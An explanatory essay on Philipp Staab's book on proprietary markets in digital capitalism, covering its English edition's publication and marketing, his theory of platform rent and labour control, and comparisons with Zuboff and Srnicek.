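# Philipp Staab's "Markets and Power in Digital Capitalism" and its English-language reception

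## What is the book, and how was it presented to English readers?

*Markets and power in digital capitalism* is a book by the German sociologist Philipp Staab about the largest internet companies and how they make their money. Manchester University Press published it in March 2024 as an updated English edition of *Digitaler Kapitalismus*, which Suhrkamp published in German in 2019. Staab is professor of the sociology of the future of work at Humboldt University of Berlin and the Einstein Center Digital Future. His main claim is that companies such as Google, Apple, Amazon and Tencent profit less from making things than from owning the markets in which other people trade, which he calls proprietary markets.

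A platform, in this literature, is a digital service that lets separate groups of people deal with one another. Amazon's website connects shoppers with independent traders, and Apple's App Store connects phone owners with app developers. The company that runs the platform decides who can use it and on what terms, but need not make or own what the users exchange.

Staab uses "digital capitalism" to mean the form of capitalism that the large internet companies lead. Looking back on the German edition in *Digitaler Kapitalismus – drei Jahre später* (2022), he described digital capitalism as, for now, a capitalism inside capitalism, as industrial capitalism once was, and not yet the way the whole economy works. It is based in the commercial internet, the part of the network that companies run for profit. In an interview with Peter Nowak, *Produktive soziale Konflikte* (2019), he more bluntly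 described its core as a programme for privatising markets, and added that the usual talk about the rise of platforms does not make this clear enough.

### From Suhrkamp to Manchester

The phrase "digital capitalism" came up before the book, in 2014, when Staab and the sociologist Oliver Nachtwey needed a heading for a special issue of the journal *Mittelweg 36*. Staab remembers Nachtwey calling it out. Staab then spent about five years on empirical studies of venture capital, production and work, and wrote the book to take stock of them so far. Suhrkamp released *Digitaler Kapitalismus* on 27 October 2019, and in 2021 it won Staab the Hans Matthöfer Prize for economic journalism. The jury, whose statement Suhrkamp reproduces on its page for foreign publishers, praised him for showing that internet companies constitute markets as well as compete in them, and concluded that economic policy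 for the internet needs a fundamental rethink. Suhrkamp sold the English world rights to Manchester and the Turkish rights to Ketebe.

The English edition took more than four years. Staab attributes the delay to the spring of 2020, when publishers cut their programmes, some of them drastically, and he had to look after and teach his children at home. In 2022 he promised that the translation would include updated empirical data. The data needed updating, since by his figures Amazon's market value had risen from about $915 billion in 2019 to $1,683 billion in 2022. He had also warned in the book about the risks of speculative investment in digital companies, and by 2022 he could point to a wave of start-up bankruptcies.

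How much the text was updated is less clear. The English edition opens with a "Preface to the updated English edition", so Staab and the press present it as more than a plain translation. But the publisher's summary of the chapter *Financial capitalism online* describes the time since the 2008/09 crisis as "roughly the past ten years", which fits 2019 much better than 2024. This is only weak evidence that the update was limited, because the summary may be older than the chapter.

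Manchester's page for the book doesn't credit a translator, and neither do the booksellers' entries. Frankfurt Rights, an online marketplace for publishing rights, wrongly lists English as the original language of *Markets and power in digital capitalism*.

The hardback appeared on 5 March 2024, according to the German bookseller Schweitzer, and Manchester University Press priced it at £20. The bookseller Tomlinsons announced a paperback for 5 September 2025 at £14.99, and Lehmanns, in Switzerland, gave the same date, but both listed it as not yet available. The Australian bookseller Abbey's gave a later date, 2 January 2026, and was taking pre-orders. These listings show that a paperback was announced, but not that it reached shops. On 7 January 2026, Cambridge University Press put the chapters on its online service Cambridge Core, with free summaries of several of them, which gave readers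 with access to a university library another way to read the book.

### A new title and fewer pages

The full German title is *Digitaler Kapitalismus. Markt und Herrschaft in der Ökonomie der Unknappheit*. *Herrschaft* means rule or domination. *Unknappheit* is an unusual word, literally "un-scarcity". Suhrkamp translates the subtitle for foreign publishers as "Market and Hegemony in the Economy of Superabundance". Manchester kept the market and the domination, softened to "power", moved "digital capitalism" to the end and dropped superabundance altogether. (Staab, in his 2022 essay, misquotes his own subtitle as *Macht und Herrschaft*, "power and domination", which is halfway to the English title.)

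The English cover leaves out the German edition's reference to superabundance. The omission matters because Staab's argument rests partly on the idea that demand in rich economies is largely saturated. Translating the German title literally as *Digital Capitalism* would have repeated the title of an earlier book by Dan Schiller, a historian of technology whom Staab credits with the first ambitious study under that name.

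The German book has 345 pages and the English one 184. This difference is poor evidence that the text was heavily cut, because the English page is nearly 40 per cent larger in area and the size of the type could account for more of the gap. The chapters that can be compared have also shrunk by about the same proportion. According to the German table of contents, the introduction runs to 44 pages, the historical chapter to 21 and the chapter on finance to 76; in English they take 20, 10 and 34. The first four chapters have the same titles in both languages.

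### The order of the argument

Some publishers' websites count the introduction as chapter 1 and others do not, so it is safer to identify chapters by title.

Staab relies throughout on the economist Joseph Schumpeter, especially *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy*. He takes from it a theory of monopoly and a method of studying new companies that are reorganising whole industries to see where capitalism may be heading. Staab admits that extrapolating from a few leading companies yields only a scenario, which he calls a "theory in the subjunctive", of what capitalism would look like if their model became dominant.

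In *Introduction: after neoliberalism*, Staab treats the rise of the big digital companies as a response to two problems, long economic stagnation and the surplus capital that built up after the crisis of 2008/09. The "after" in the title refers to his argument that neoliberal economic theory has no room for a company that privatises the market itself, even though neoliberals are generally happy to privatise.

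*The roots of digital capitalism* goes back to the 1970s, when growth in the rich countries faltered but digital technology kept growing through repeated crises. Companies bought computers to automate their factories and needed communications technology to coordinate production and finance across the globe. Governments helped by funding basic research, buying the young industry's products (often for the military) and deregulating telecommunications. Staab uses differences in how countries privatised in the 1990s to explain why today's giants arose in the United States and not in Europe or Japan, which were also leading technology regions then.

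In the next chapter, *Financial capitalism online*, Staab first describes how the technology industry sells banks the systems for high-speed trading and Wall Street supplies the industry with capital. He then compares banks, which create money by issuing credit, more or less with a keystroke, to internet companies, which copy digital goods at almost no cost. Both therefore earn revenue by selling access to something that is not scarce for them, and Staab concludes that the most successful digital companies took their business practices from finance. A large part of the chapter covers venture capital, which investors put into young companies in return for a share of them. Staab regards it as a strong driver of economic crisis, and thinks the years after 2008/09 resembled the 1990s, which ended in the dotcom crash.

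*A system of proprietary markets* is the longest chapter, at 35 pages, and by Staab's account the core of the book. In it he argues that the leading companies place themselves between producers and buyers and in effect tax the transactions. He calls this a new "production model", though he concedes in a footnote to his 2022 essay that "distribution model" would be more accurate. He kept the first term to show his debt to regulation theory, a school of political economy that divides the history of capitalism into phases.

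Two chapters on consequences follow. In *Work in digital capitalism*, Staab argues that whatever a platform takes from its suppliers leaves them less money for wages. He adds that the tools companies built to control sellers, such as tracking, ratings and scores, have spread to controlling workers through the gig economy, office software and wearable devices in factories. He also discusses how workers resist and where digital control fails. In his 2022 essay, he cautions that it would be wrong to treat any of this as the central cause of pressure on wages today.

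In *Privatised mercantilism, inequality and conflict*, Staab finds a precedent for digital capitalism in the age of state-granted trade monopolies, when rulers and merchants saw the world economy as a zero-sum game. Those monopolies enriched the rulers who granted them, but he thinks the state loses today. He also argues that the big companies have formed an alliance of capital and consumers against labour. Because most people are both consumers and workers, they have reasons to be on both sides, so Staab thinks open social conflict over digital capitalism is unlikely.

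The book's seven-page conclusion is titled "Can there be a European-style digital capitalism?" In it, Staab sees two jobs for the state, defending a democratic public sphere against the dictates of the market and acting as an entrepreneur in a new digital industrial policy. He has since conceded that he dealt with both far too briefly. Much of the relevant policy did not exist when he gathered his material. Germany's 2017 law on social media still relied heavily on the companies to regulate themselves, and the European Union adopted a more ambitious package only in 2022. That year Staab also published *Counter-Hegemonic Neoliberalism*, an article with Sandra Sieron and Dominik Piétron on how to make sense of the EU's platform regulation.

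### How the press sold it

At least three descriptions of the English book are in circulation, and they do not promise quite the same thing.

The description for rights buyers on Frankfurt Rights is the most political. The copywriter opens with "In the digital age, markets become property" and writes that the liberal idea of the market as a place of free exchange "has gone out of the window". Surveillance is presented as a way for companies to control markets and workers. This is close to Staab's own argument, except that the copywriter promises that conflicts over the future of the economy "will be decisive for life chances", while Staab devotes part of a chapter to why such conflict is unlikely.

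A New Zealand library supplier, Library Supply, carries a second version, which follows Suhrkamp's German text closely. It describes the internet giants as having "literally privatised the market". It keeps Suhrkamp's sentence about the shift from selling things to owning markets but omits the phrase "in the age of superabundance". The English title also omits the reference to superabundance.

Manchester's own description, which most booksellers have copied, still centres on proprietary markets but gives surveillance more prominence. Suhrkamp had written of digital surveillance and evaluation penetrating areas of the economy. Manchester writes that they "have infiltrated every aspect of our lives", and ends by inviting readers to confront "the realities of surveillance capitalism". That is Shoshana Zuboff's term for an economy that turns records of human behaviour into predictions for sale.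 It appears in none of the chapter titles, and in none of the publishers' summaries of the chapters before the conclusion. The press had an obvious commercial reason to borrow a phrase that many readers already knew, and the e-book's keywords include "Zuboff" and "Platform Capitalism" alongside "Schumpeter" and "Marxism". The book, however, is mainly about who owns markets rather than how companies spy on people.

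Oddly, several booksellers file the book under macroeconomics or the law of capital markets, but not under sociology, Staab's own discipline.

Manchester also printed endorsements from three scholars. Unlike reviews, these are requested by the publisher, which prints the ones that help. Nick Srnicek, who wrote *Platform Capitalism*, calls the book fascinating and says it sheds new light on the "peculiar economic power of big tech". Cecilia Rikap, who wrote *Capitalism, Power and Innovation*, comes closest to stating the thesis when she says of the companies that "they are not just market players, they are the market". She also emphasizes their capture of data and new technologies. A fourth quotation on the page, "Jargon-free, well-argued, and thought-provoking", comes from Diane Coyle's review in the *Financial Times*. Some lay readers of the German edition, by contrast, wrote to Staab that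 they had found it too academic.

The third endorsement, by Aaron Benanav, who wrote *Automation and the Future of Work*, is the most specific about what kind of book this is. He calls it "refreshingly grounded" and Schumpeterian, and praises Staab for "rejecting hyperbolic narratives". In the description a few lines above it on Manchester's page, technology giants "reign supreme" and have already transformed "capitalism as we know it". Benanav's endorsement is the better guide to Staab, who describes his own theory as tentative.

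## How does a proprietary market work?

Staab's explanation starts with long stagnation and the surplus capital left by the crisis of 2008/09. He traces the stagnation to overproduction, meaning that since the 1970s companies in rich countries have been able to make more than they can profitably sell. The big technology companies did very well after the crisis. By Staab's figures, Apple rose from 41st among the world's most valuable companies in 2008 to first in 2013, and Google climbed 33 places to third.

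The technology companies also piled up cash. Staab (2022), in *Digitale Gesellschaft zwischen Herrschaft und Innovation*, compared their reserves with those of German industry. At the end of the 2019 financial year, Apple held $206 billion, Microsoft $134 billion and Google $120 billion, while Volkswagen held about $23 billion. Staab thinks the technology companies spend this money mainly on gaining control of markets and taking over basic infrastructure.

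Staab turns to Schumpeter for a theory of that kind of power. Schumpeter regarded monopoly as a normal part of capitalism and thought that the competition that matters comes from new goods and new technology, not from lower prices. The first company to introduce them may dominate its industry for a time, and its profits can pay for the next innovation. Unlike Schumpeter's monopolist, who makes something, Staab's leading companies earn most of their money from what other people make, and he attributes their behaviour to "the calculations of rentiers" more than to enterprise. Voß (2019) noted in *Märkte in Privatbesitz*, an early review of the German edition, that Schumpeter worried that creative entrepreneurs would lose their importance, whereas Staab describes companies that retreat into trade and still make gigantic profits.

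### From making goods to owning markets

Staab takes his history of how this came about from regulation theory. In the decades after the Second World War, under what is called Fordism, after Henry Ford, large manufacturers sold uniform goods, such as cars and washing machines, to households that did not yet own them. Under post-Fordism, most households already had these goods, so manufacturers had to tempt them with variety, and competition sharpened. Staab associates Fordism with producers' markets and post-Fordism with consumers' markets. In digital capitalism he sees merchants' markets, where the company between makers and buyers has the most power. He describes the big platforms as "not primarily producers who act on markets, but markets on which producers act".

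All this depends on the premise of superabundance, which Diane Coyle disputes in her review. Cooiman (2022), in *Auf der Suche nach dem analytischen Kern*, quotes passages from the German book that distinguish the premise's demand side from its supply side. On the demand side, buyers in rich economies already have most of what they want, so selling more goods is no longer a reliable source of profit. On the supply side, anyone can copy a song, an e-book or a video game at almost no cost. Strictly speaking, Staab's word *Unknappheit* refers to the supply side, and he calls the demand-side problem market saturation.

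A proprietary market is supposed to solve both problems. Economic sociologists usually treat scarcity as a precondition for a market. Staab reverses this, arguing that the owner of a proprietary market creates scarcity by controlling access to goods that would otherwise be abundant. The owner also makes buying so convenient that sellers can find customers even when demand is weak. Only the solution to weak demand applies to much of what Amazon sells, because physical goods such as shoes can't be copied for free.

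### Why cheap copying does not end profit

Cheap copying could just as easily ruin these companies, as the writers Paul Mason and Jeremy Rifkin both expected. They argued that competition pushes prices down towards marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. For digital goods that cost is close to zero, which leaves no room for profit. They thought cheaper hardware, robots and 3D printing would do the same to other industries, while people increasingly made things together outside companies. Mason allowed that companies could try to hold prices up by building monopolies, but he expected open-source software and peer production to defeat them in the end.

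Staab and Nachtwey (2016) replied in *Market and Labour Control in Digital Capitalism* with a case study of Amazon and briefer observations on Google, Apple, Microsoft and Facebook. They argue that near-zero copying costs help to create monopolies. Software is expensive to develop and almost free to copy, so the company with the most users has the lowest cost per user and can afford to give its product away to attract more. Many digital products also become more useful as more people use them, which economists call a network effect. Where network effects and economies of scale occur together, large companies tend to get larger and small ones fall behind.

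Neither effect guarantees that a monopoly will last. Railway and telephone companies were safe because a competitor would have had to build a second network. Online, a good idea and some venture capital were for a while enough to displace a market leader, as when Google overtook Yahoo in search. Staab and Nachtwey think that Mason and Rifkin had this early period in mind, and that the large companies that survived it have since learned to protect themselves.

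The companies build what the two sociologists call socio-technical ecosystems, in which a company's devices, software and services work together. A company buys its competitors, and then buys companies in fields that seem unrelated to its own. Google, for example, bought Nest, which made smart thermostats, to get into the market for connected homes. A device such as an iPad or a Kindle then brings the customer into the ecosystem. Once customers have stored their files in the company's cloud, its other services connect to what is already there, and customers are locked in because they risk losing data if they leave.

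In *Aspektkapitalismen*, a reply to critics, Staab (2022) cited retention rates of around 90 per cent for mobile operating systems. He concluded that having a choice between Google's Android and Apple's iOS hardly matters in practice to phone buyers. The figure is weaker evidence than he suggests, because it doesn't separate users who are stuck with their phones from those who are happy with them.

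Amazon's book business shows how a company can turn this position into power over its suppliers. Amazon began as a bookseller and grew until, in Staab and Nachtwey's judgement, no publisher could survive without it. It then demanded above-average discounts. In 2014 its Kindle accounted for over two thirds of e-book sales in the United States. Amazon also let authors publish their own e-books and keep a larger share of the revenue than a publisher would pay them, but it dictated the pricing policy and later switched from paying per download to paying per page read. Staab and Nachtwey thought that Amazon ultimately wanted to make publishers superfluous, but ten years later there are still many publishers.

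### Platforms and meta-platforms

Only some platforms are proprietary markets in Staab's sense. A food-delivery app connects restaurants with customers, but it needs a place in Apple's or Google's app store to reach most of them. Staab calls Android and Amazon meta-platforms because they serve as the market for an ever wider range of products and services, including other companies' platforms. Important markets become almost impossible to reach without them. In his reply to critics, he uses "meta-platform" and "proprietary market" more or less interchangeably.

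Staab expects the owners' future growth to come mainly from controlling infrastructure. One of his examples is Google Maps. Many public transport operators give Google their timetables and live data, so people in Berlin can look up a bus on the same map where they can book a taxi, a hire car or an electric scooter. Google earns money on those bookings, and Staab argues that this gives it a reason to promote the taxi over the bus.

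Cloud computing, the renting out of servers and software over the internet, fits the idea of a proprietary market less neatly. Netflix runs exclusively on Amazon's cloud, and Staab calls Amazon's earnings from this another form of rent. Cooiman objects that Amazon sells cloud services to companies of every kind, against strong competition, and could do so just as profitably without its online shop. In the second quarter of 2016, cloud services earned Amazon $718 million in operating income, slightly more than North American retail did, and by 2022 Cooiman put them at more than half of the company's profits. Staab answered that Amazon and Microsoft had pulled well ahead of the other providers and that customers would find their systems very expensive to leave. That is a good argument that customers are locked in, but a company that rents servers from Amazon isn't a seller in Amazon's market,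 so the theory has to be stretched to include it.

### Control and rent

The owner of a market sets its rules. Staab distinguishes control over information (who supplies and receives which data), access (who may sell), prices (what sellers may charge) and performance (how they must deliver). Information control is the basis of the other three and, in his view, separates Amazon from the organiser of a flea market. During the pandemic, for instance, Amazon had to decide which goods to accept and ship first, and how much face masks and disinfectant could cost. Staab argues that a private company was settling questions of public supply outside any effective democratic control.

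The owner charges sellers for entry. Staab estimates that they hand over between 20 and 90 per cent of their revenue, depending on the market, though he doesn't say which markets lie at which end. He calls this income rent because running the market costs very little compared with the profit it brings. He argues that a company buying an advert above Google's search results is also paying to enter a market, since a seller whom nobody sees is not effectively in it. The owner subsidises buyers, for example with free services, and sellers have to go where the buyers are.

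### Have the giants left competition?

Staab's account of competition between the giants has changed over time. In 2016 he and Nachtwey argued that the companies' products were converging, so that Google and Amazon increasingly competed even though Google made its money from advertising and Amazon from retail. They described this as an oligopoly, a market with a few large suppliers, and drew on the Marxist economists Paul Baran and Paul Sweezy to explain how it works. Companies in an oligopoly can keep prices high and compete by cutting costs, above all labour costs. Staab and Nachtwey conceded that Mason might be right, "although not for the right reasons", to say that the giants fail to build stable monopolies.

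In the book, by contrast, the leading companies have largely left competition by becoming markets themselves. Staab has since said that competition between a few giants is central to Schumpeter's idea of monopoly. The two accounts can be combined if the companies no longer compete inside the markets they own, where sellers compete instead, but still compete with one another to own markets. On this reading, the claim that they have left competition is too strong, and an owner can't charge whatever it likes because sellers may be able to move to another market.

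### An invented seller

An invented example illustrates how much an owner can charge. A seller has an item that costs £80 to supply and sells for £100. The seller must choose between selling 1,000 units on a platform and 100 outside it.

| Where the seller trades | Seller's profit per unit | Seller's total profit | Platform owner's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform, 10% commission | £10 | £10,000 | £10,000 |
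| Platform, 15% commission | £5 | £5,000 | £15,000 |
| Platform, 18% commission | £2 | £2,000 | £18,000 |
| Outside the platform | £20 | £2,000 | £0 |

The seller makes twice as much per unit outside as on the platform at 10 per cent commission, but sells so little there that leaving doesn't pay until commission passes 18 per cent. At that point the owner is taking £18,000 of the £20,000 that remains after the cost of the goods. In general:

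highest commission = profit margin × (1 − outside sales ÷ platform sales)

Here that is 20% × (1 − 100/1,000) = 18%.

Lock-in raises the limit on commission. Suppose leaving would cost the seller £1,500 in new software and lost reviews. The seller would then gain only £500 by leaving, and stays until commission reaches 19.5 per cent. Lock-in among buyers can matter far more. If 500 buyers were willing to follow the seller elsewhere, the owner could charge only 10 per cent. If the owner can keep 400 of them, the limit rises back to 18 per cent. Staab's evidence about phone users therefore matters to a theory that is mostly about sellers.

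The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

- **The seller must choose.** Many sellers can trade in several places at once. If the 100 outside sales come on top of the 1,000, the seller has no reason to leave until commission reaches 20 per cent and the profit on the platform is gone.
- **There is no good rival.** A second platform that offered 500 sales at 10 per cent commission would earn the seller £5,000, and the first owner could then charge no more than 15 per cent.
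- **The price stays at £100.** A seller who can raise it passes some of the commission on to buyers.
- **The item costs £80 to supply.** If it cost nothing to copy, the margin would be 100 per cent and the highest commission 90 per cent.

The last assumption connects the example to superabundance. Our seller would earn nothing at 20 per cent, the bottom of Staab's range. An app developer could pay much more and still make money on every copy, though the developer must also recover the cost of writing the app. The very high rents Staab has in mind are possible only where sellers have large margins, most obviously on goods that cost almost nothing to copy.

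For physical goods, the second assumption is the most doubtful. Cooiman points out that someone who makes irons can sell them through Otto.de, Kaufland and many other online retailers. Shopify, which provides traders with infrastructure for selling online, handles nearly half as much trade as Amazon's marketplace. Staab answers that no rival matches Amazon's scale, and he puts its share of German online retail at about 53 per cent in 2021. But that still leaves 47 per cent elsewhere, a much better alternative than the one sale in ten I assumed for the invented seller.

 

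Other goods are hardly sold on such markets. Kraemer and Gasser (2022), in *Politische Ökonomie ohne Soziologie?*, give petrol, luxury fashion, regional wine and prescription medicines as examples.

### Less money for wages and more control at work

When the commission rises from 10 to 15 per cent, the invented seller makes £5 less on each unit. If wages make up £40 of the £80 cost, cutting them by an eighth would restore the old profit, and so would getting the same work done in fewer paid hours. Staab expects sellers to respond in this way. The platform makes this more likely because it also intensifies competition among sellers.

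The owners also put pressure on workers, because they compete with one another partly through efficiency. Staab matches each of the four kinds of market control to a tool of algorithmic management, the use of software to direct and assess workers.

| Control in the market | Counterpart at work | Effect on workers |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Tracking | Supplies the data for the other controls |
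| Access | Ratings | Excludes some workers |
| Prices | Scores | Holds down pay |
| Performance | Unequal access to information | Makes work more intense |

Staab and Nachtwey's main example was Amazon's warehouses. Hand scanners showed workers the shortest route to each item and recorded their location and how many articles they handled, so managers could compare them with their colleagues. Staab and Nachtwey call this digital Taylorism, after Frederick Taylor, the American engineer who broke factory work into measured steps. Because workers mostly followed the scanner's instructions, new ones needed only three to five hours of training, according to union officials, and Amazon could easily replace them. Before Christmas, some warehouses employed more temporary than regular staff.

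Staab and Nachtwey see the same pattern on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks, which about half a million people were using in 2014. These workers are formally independent and have none of the protection of a job, yet software supervises them closely. Workers do find ways around such systems, but Staab concluded from his own research that managers often notice the workarounds and then either block them or put them to use.

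The warehouse evidence supports only part of the argument. It comes largely from union officials and press reports, and it concerns people who work for Amazon, not for the companies that sell through it. It shows how a market owner controls labour, but not that commissions push down wages at the sellers. To test that claim, researchers would need to compare pay at similar companies that depend on a platform to different degrees.

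### Privatised mercantilism

Staab compares digital capitalism to the mercantilism of the state-granted trade monopolies, which was also a strategy for a world without growth. Monopolies such as the East India Company also exercised something close to government authority. Staab calls digital capitalism the return of a rather early form of capitalist accumulation, and he admits that he overused the word "new" in the book.

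Staab calls today's mercantilism privatised because the profits no longer go to rulers, who spent part of them on developing domestic markets. The comparison fits how the companies earn their money better than how they gained their monopolies. A chartered company could use the law to keep rivals out, whereas Amazon's rivals are legally free to compete and are mostly held back by the difficulty of matching its scale.

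Private ownership of markets is also why Staab places digital capitalism after neoliberalism. Neoliberals assume that private owners compete in a neutral market that none of them owns. On Amazon or in the App Store, one company writes the rules and profits from the outcome. When privatisation extends to the market itself, the usual argument for it, that competition will keep private owners in check, no longer holds.

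Staab does not think neoliberal politics has also ended. He describes European disputes over digital markets as a conflict between elites, who still want privatisation and better conditions for competition.

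## How does Staab's theory differ from Zuboff's and Srnicek's?

Many of Staab's English-language readers will already know Shoshana Zuboff's theory of surveillance capitalism or Nick Srnicek's theory of platform capitalism. The three writers discuss mostly the same companies but disagree about what those companies sell. Zuboff thinks they sell predictions about people, Srnicek thinks they sell services built on data, and Staab thinks they sell access to a market.

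### Zuboff: predictions for sale

Zuboff trained as a social psychologist and made her career at Harvard Business School. In her 2019 book, *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, she defines surveillance capitalism as the claiming of "human experience as free raw material for translation into behavioral ..." (quoted in Current Affairs, *Putting the ‘Capitalism’ in ‘Surveillance Capitalism’*, 2021).

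Zuboff's argument starts with Google's early years, as Rob Lucas explains in a New Left Review essay on her work. Google recorded what people did when they searched and used the records to improve its search engine. Zuboff doesn't object to this, since users got a better service in return. But Google had no dependable income, and when its investors demanded one after the dotcom crash, it began using the records to target adverts as well. Zuboff uses the term "behavioural surplus" for the data a company takes beyond what its service needs. The company turns this surplus into "prediction products", estimates of what people will do next, and sells them to advertisers.

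Better predictions earn more money, so companies want more data and more kinds of it, from phones, televisions, cars and toys. The most reliable way to predict behaviour is to steer it. One of Zuboff's examples is Pokémon Go, a phone game played on real streets, which led players to businesses that had paid for the visits. The economist Benjamin Held stresses, in *Im Zeitalter des Überwachungskapitalismus* (2021), that Zuboff objects to companies turning people's experience into data for others' purposes, whether or not they pay for the data.

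Zuboff has since widened her argument. Lucas notes that in her book, Apple was still the company that might have led capitalism somewhere better. In *Surveillance Capitalism or Democracy*, Zuboff (2022) counts Apple, Amazon and Microsoft among the surveillance capitalists, alongside Google and Facebook. She describes the five as an oligopoly but allows that each may also have a monopoly in its own field, such as mass retail or mobile services. This brings her closer to Staab, and both use the pandemic to show private companies taking over public decisions. Staab's example is Amazon deciding which goods to ship, while Zuboff's is Apple and Google using their control of digital infrastructure to overrule governments.

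Lucas has several objections. The same record of a search can both improve the results and target an advert, so nobody can say which data are surplus. Copying data takes nothing away from the user, so "dispossession", another of Zuboff's terms, is an odd word for it. A company also could never sell complete certainty about shoppers, because their money is limited and guaranteeing a sale to one advertiser would take it from another.

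Lucas also points out that advertising is a cost to the companies that buy it, which limits how far Google and Facebook can drive the whole economy. The commissions in Staab's theory also come out of other companies' earnings, so the same limit applies. Staab can accept this more easily than Zuboff, because he already describes the income as rent.

### Srnicek: data as a raw material

Srnicek (2017), in *Platform Capitalism*, begins with American manufacturers, which dominated world markets after 1945. By the mid-1960s, German and Japanese companies were undercutting them. This led to the overproduction that Staab also starts from. Manufacturers cut stocks and staff, fought the unions and moved work to cheaper places, but their competitors did the same and profits stayed low. Companies then turned to data for growth. A platform is good at collecting data because its users can deal with one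 another only through it, so it can record everything they do there.

Srnicek divides platforms into five types:

- **Advertising platforms**, such as Google and Facebook, use data about their users to sell advertising space.
- **Cloud platforms**, such as Amazon Web Services, rent out computing power and software.
- **Industrial platforms**, such as those of Siemens and General Electric, connect the machines in factories and collect data from them.
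- **Product platforms** rent out goods or sell subscriptions to them. Rolls-Royce charges airlines for each hour they use a jet engine, and data from the engine's sensors help it keep rival maintenance firms out.
- **Lean platforms**, such as Uber and Airbnb, own as little as possible and leave the cars and flats to other people. Srnicek thought they would probably fall apart within a few years, which was wrong about both of these.

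This is a much broader group of companies than Staab's. Rolls-Royce, for instance, owns engines but not a market where other companies sell them.

Srnicek largely leaves Apple out because he regards it as an ordinary electronics manufacturer, which made 68 per cent of its revenue from iPhones and only 8 per cent from iTunes and the App Store. These figures, from around 2016, pose a difficulty for Staab, who treats Apple as one of the leading owners of markets. He could answer that revenue is not profit, and that an app store costs far less to run than a phone costs to make. Even so, its reliance on phone sales makes Apple at least partly a traditional producer.

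Srnicek expects competition to change platforms in four ways. They will collect more and more data. They will try to occupy positions that others have to pass through, as Google did when it gave Android to phone makers for free and took more than 80 per cent of the market. They will move into one another's businesses and become more alike. They will also close off their ecosystems, as Facebook does by keeping news, video, messages and shopping inside its own service.

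Google's purchase of the thermostat maker Nest shows how Srnicek's approach differs from Staab's. Staab and Nachtwey explain the purchase as a way into the market for connected homes, while Srnicek explains it as a way to collect data inside them, though both explanations could be true.

By the end of his book, Srnicek comes close to Staab, whose theory starts from platforms' income from fees and rents. In early 2016, advertising brought in 89 per cent of Google's revenue and almost 97 per cent of Facebook's. Srnicek thought this income was precarious because of recessions, regulation and ad blockers. He therefore expected platforms to move towards fees and rents, and wrote that in terms of profitability "Amazon is more the future than Google, Facebook, or Uber".

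### The three side by side

The table is an inference from what the three have written separately.

| | Zuboff | Srnicek | Staab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where profit comes from | Selling predictions of behaviour | Adverts, rents and lower costs, depending on the platform | Charging sellers for access to a market |
| What data are for | Predicting and steering people | Improving services, selling adverts and beating rivals | Controlling sellers, buyers and workers |
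| Who is harmed | Users and democracy | Workers and companies that depend on platforms | Sellers and their workers |
| How much competition remains | Little: an oligopoly | A lot, between the big platforms | Little for the owner inside its own market |
| What is new | Human behaviour becomes a commodity | The platform, as a response to an old crisis | Private companies own the market itself |
| Remedy | Abolish the extraction of behavioural data | Publicly owned platforms | A protected public sphere and a state that invests in digital industry |

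Zuboff and Staab disagree most sharply about consumers. Zuboff sees them as the main victims, whereas Staab thinks they get cheap and convenient services. According to the summary of *Work in digital capitalism*, the market's owner extracts value mainly from the supply side. Staab can therefore describe an alliance of capital and consumers against labour, which would make little sense in Zuboff's theory.

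The problems that Staab, Zuboff and Srnicek describe also need different remedies. Zuboff doesn't think antitrust law is enough, because she sees the trade in human behaviour as the root of the harm, and smaller companies could continue it. A ban on collecting behavioural data would destroy the business she describes but leave Amazon's commissions in place. Srnicek thinks antitrust cases and privacy rules may be necessary but calls them unimaginative. He wants the state to build platforms as public utilities, since he doubts that cooperatives could overcome the network effects and wealth of the existing companies. His proposal is fairly close to Staab's idea of the state as a digital entrepreneur.

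Staab also writes about Zuboff's subject, the control of behaviour, but he treats it as part of what market owners do. In *Social Media and the Digital Structural Transformation of the Public Sphere*, Staab and Thiel (2022) discuss how social media control behaviour digitally and address each user as an audience of one, and they place both practices in the context of proprietary markets. They think social media activate citizens politically more than they turn them into passive consumers.

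Held compares Staab with Zuboff from an economic point of view and concludes that Staab's theory of privatised mercantilism is more complete and easier to connect with other work. He also criticises both for paying too little attention to the material basis of the digital economy and its ecological harms.

*Commodification and Disruption*, an article in the Weizenbaum Journal, draws on Staab for how platforms make and govern markets, Srnicek for platforms as intermediaries and data as a raw material, and Zuboff for surveillance. It treats platforms, data and artificial intelligence as developments that reinforce one another, since large amounts of data are useful only with software that can analyse them. It prefers "digital capitalism" as the overall term and criticises "surveillance capitalism" for drawing attention away from market power and the exploitation of labour. One of its examples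 is Facebook's clash with Apple over the rules of the App Store, in which Facebook made its money from surveillance but needed Apple's market to reach iPhone users.

### One sale and one search

Applying the theories to everyday transactions again requires inference. If someone buys a kettle on Amazon from an independent trader, Staab's theory explains the most about the sale, because Amazon would earn its commission from the trader even if it deleted all record of the buyer the next day.

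Zuboff can explain why Amazon keeps the record, which helps it choose the products and adverts to show the buyer next. Srnicek better explains how Amazon attracted the buyer. He reports that it lost money on every Prime delivery and made up for it elsewhere. Staab's theory would explain much less if the kettle had come from Amazon's own stock, because there would have been no trader to charge.

Now suppose someone searches Google for running shoes. Shops bid in an automated auction to appear next to the results, which fits Staab's idea of paying to enter a market. The searcher has already told Google what they want, so Google could sell the advert without knowing anything else about them. Knowing their past behaviour makes the advert more valuable, for example if they usually buy expensive shoes. Zuboff's theory is stronger when an advert for shoes follows the same person to a news website,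 where they haven't asked for any.

If the person instead looks up the date of a battle, probably no advertiser will bid. Zuboff and Srnicek can both explain why Google still wants the search, because it adds to Google's data. Staab would have to count the search as one of the free services that keep buyers coming back.

None of these explanations accounts for how little Google pays for web content. Evgeny Morozov, who writes about the politics of technology, makes this point in *Critique of Techno-Feudal Reason*, a 2022 essay in New Left Review. He compares Google with Spotify, which spent $10 billion on music licences between 2006 and 2018 and was still losing money in 2020. Google doesn't pay publishers such licence fees for the pages it indexes, and Morozov thinks this explains its profits better than user data do. His argument supports Staab's focus on suppliers, although Google gains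 by not paying publishers, while Staab's market owner gains by charging sellers.

### Rentiers or competitors?

Staab's claim that the leading companies have largely left competition is harder to defend. Srnicek agrees that network effects favour monopoly, and reports that Facebook and Google took 76 per cent of online advertising revenue in the United States. But he thinks competition has changed form rather than ended, with platforms competing less on price and more for data and for control over how people use the internet. In 2016, for example, Facebook was promoting chatbots that let people order food or buy a train ticket without leaving its service, which would have made them less dependent on Google. This supports the weaker reading of Staab's claim, in which the giants still compete to own markets.

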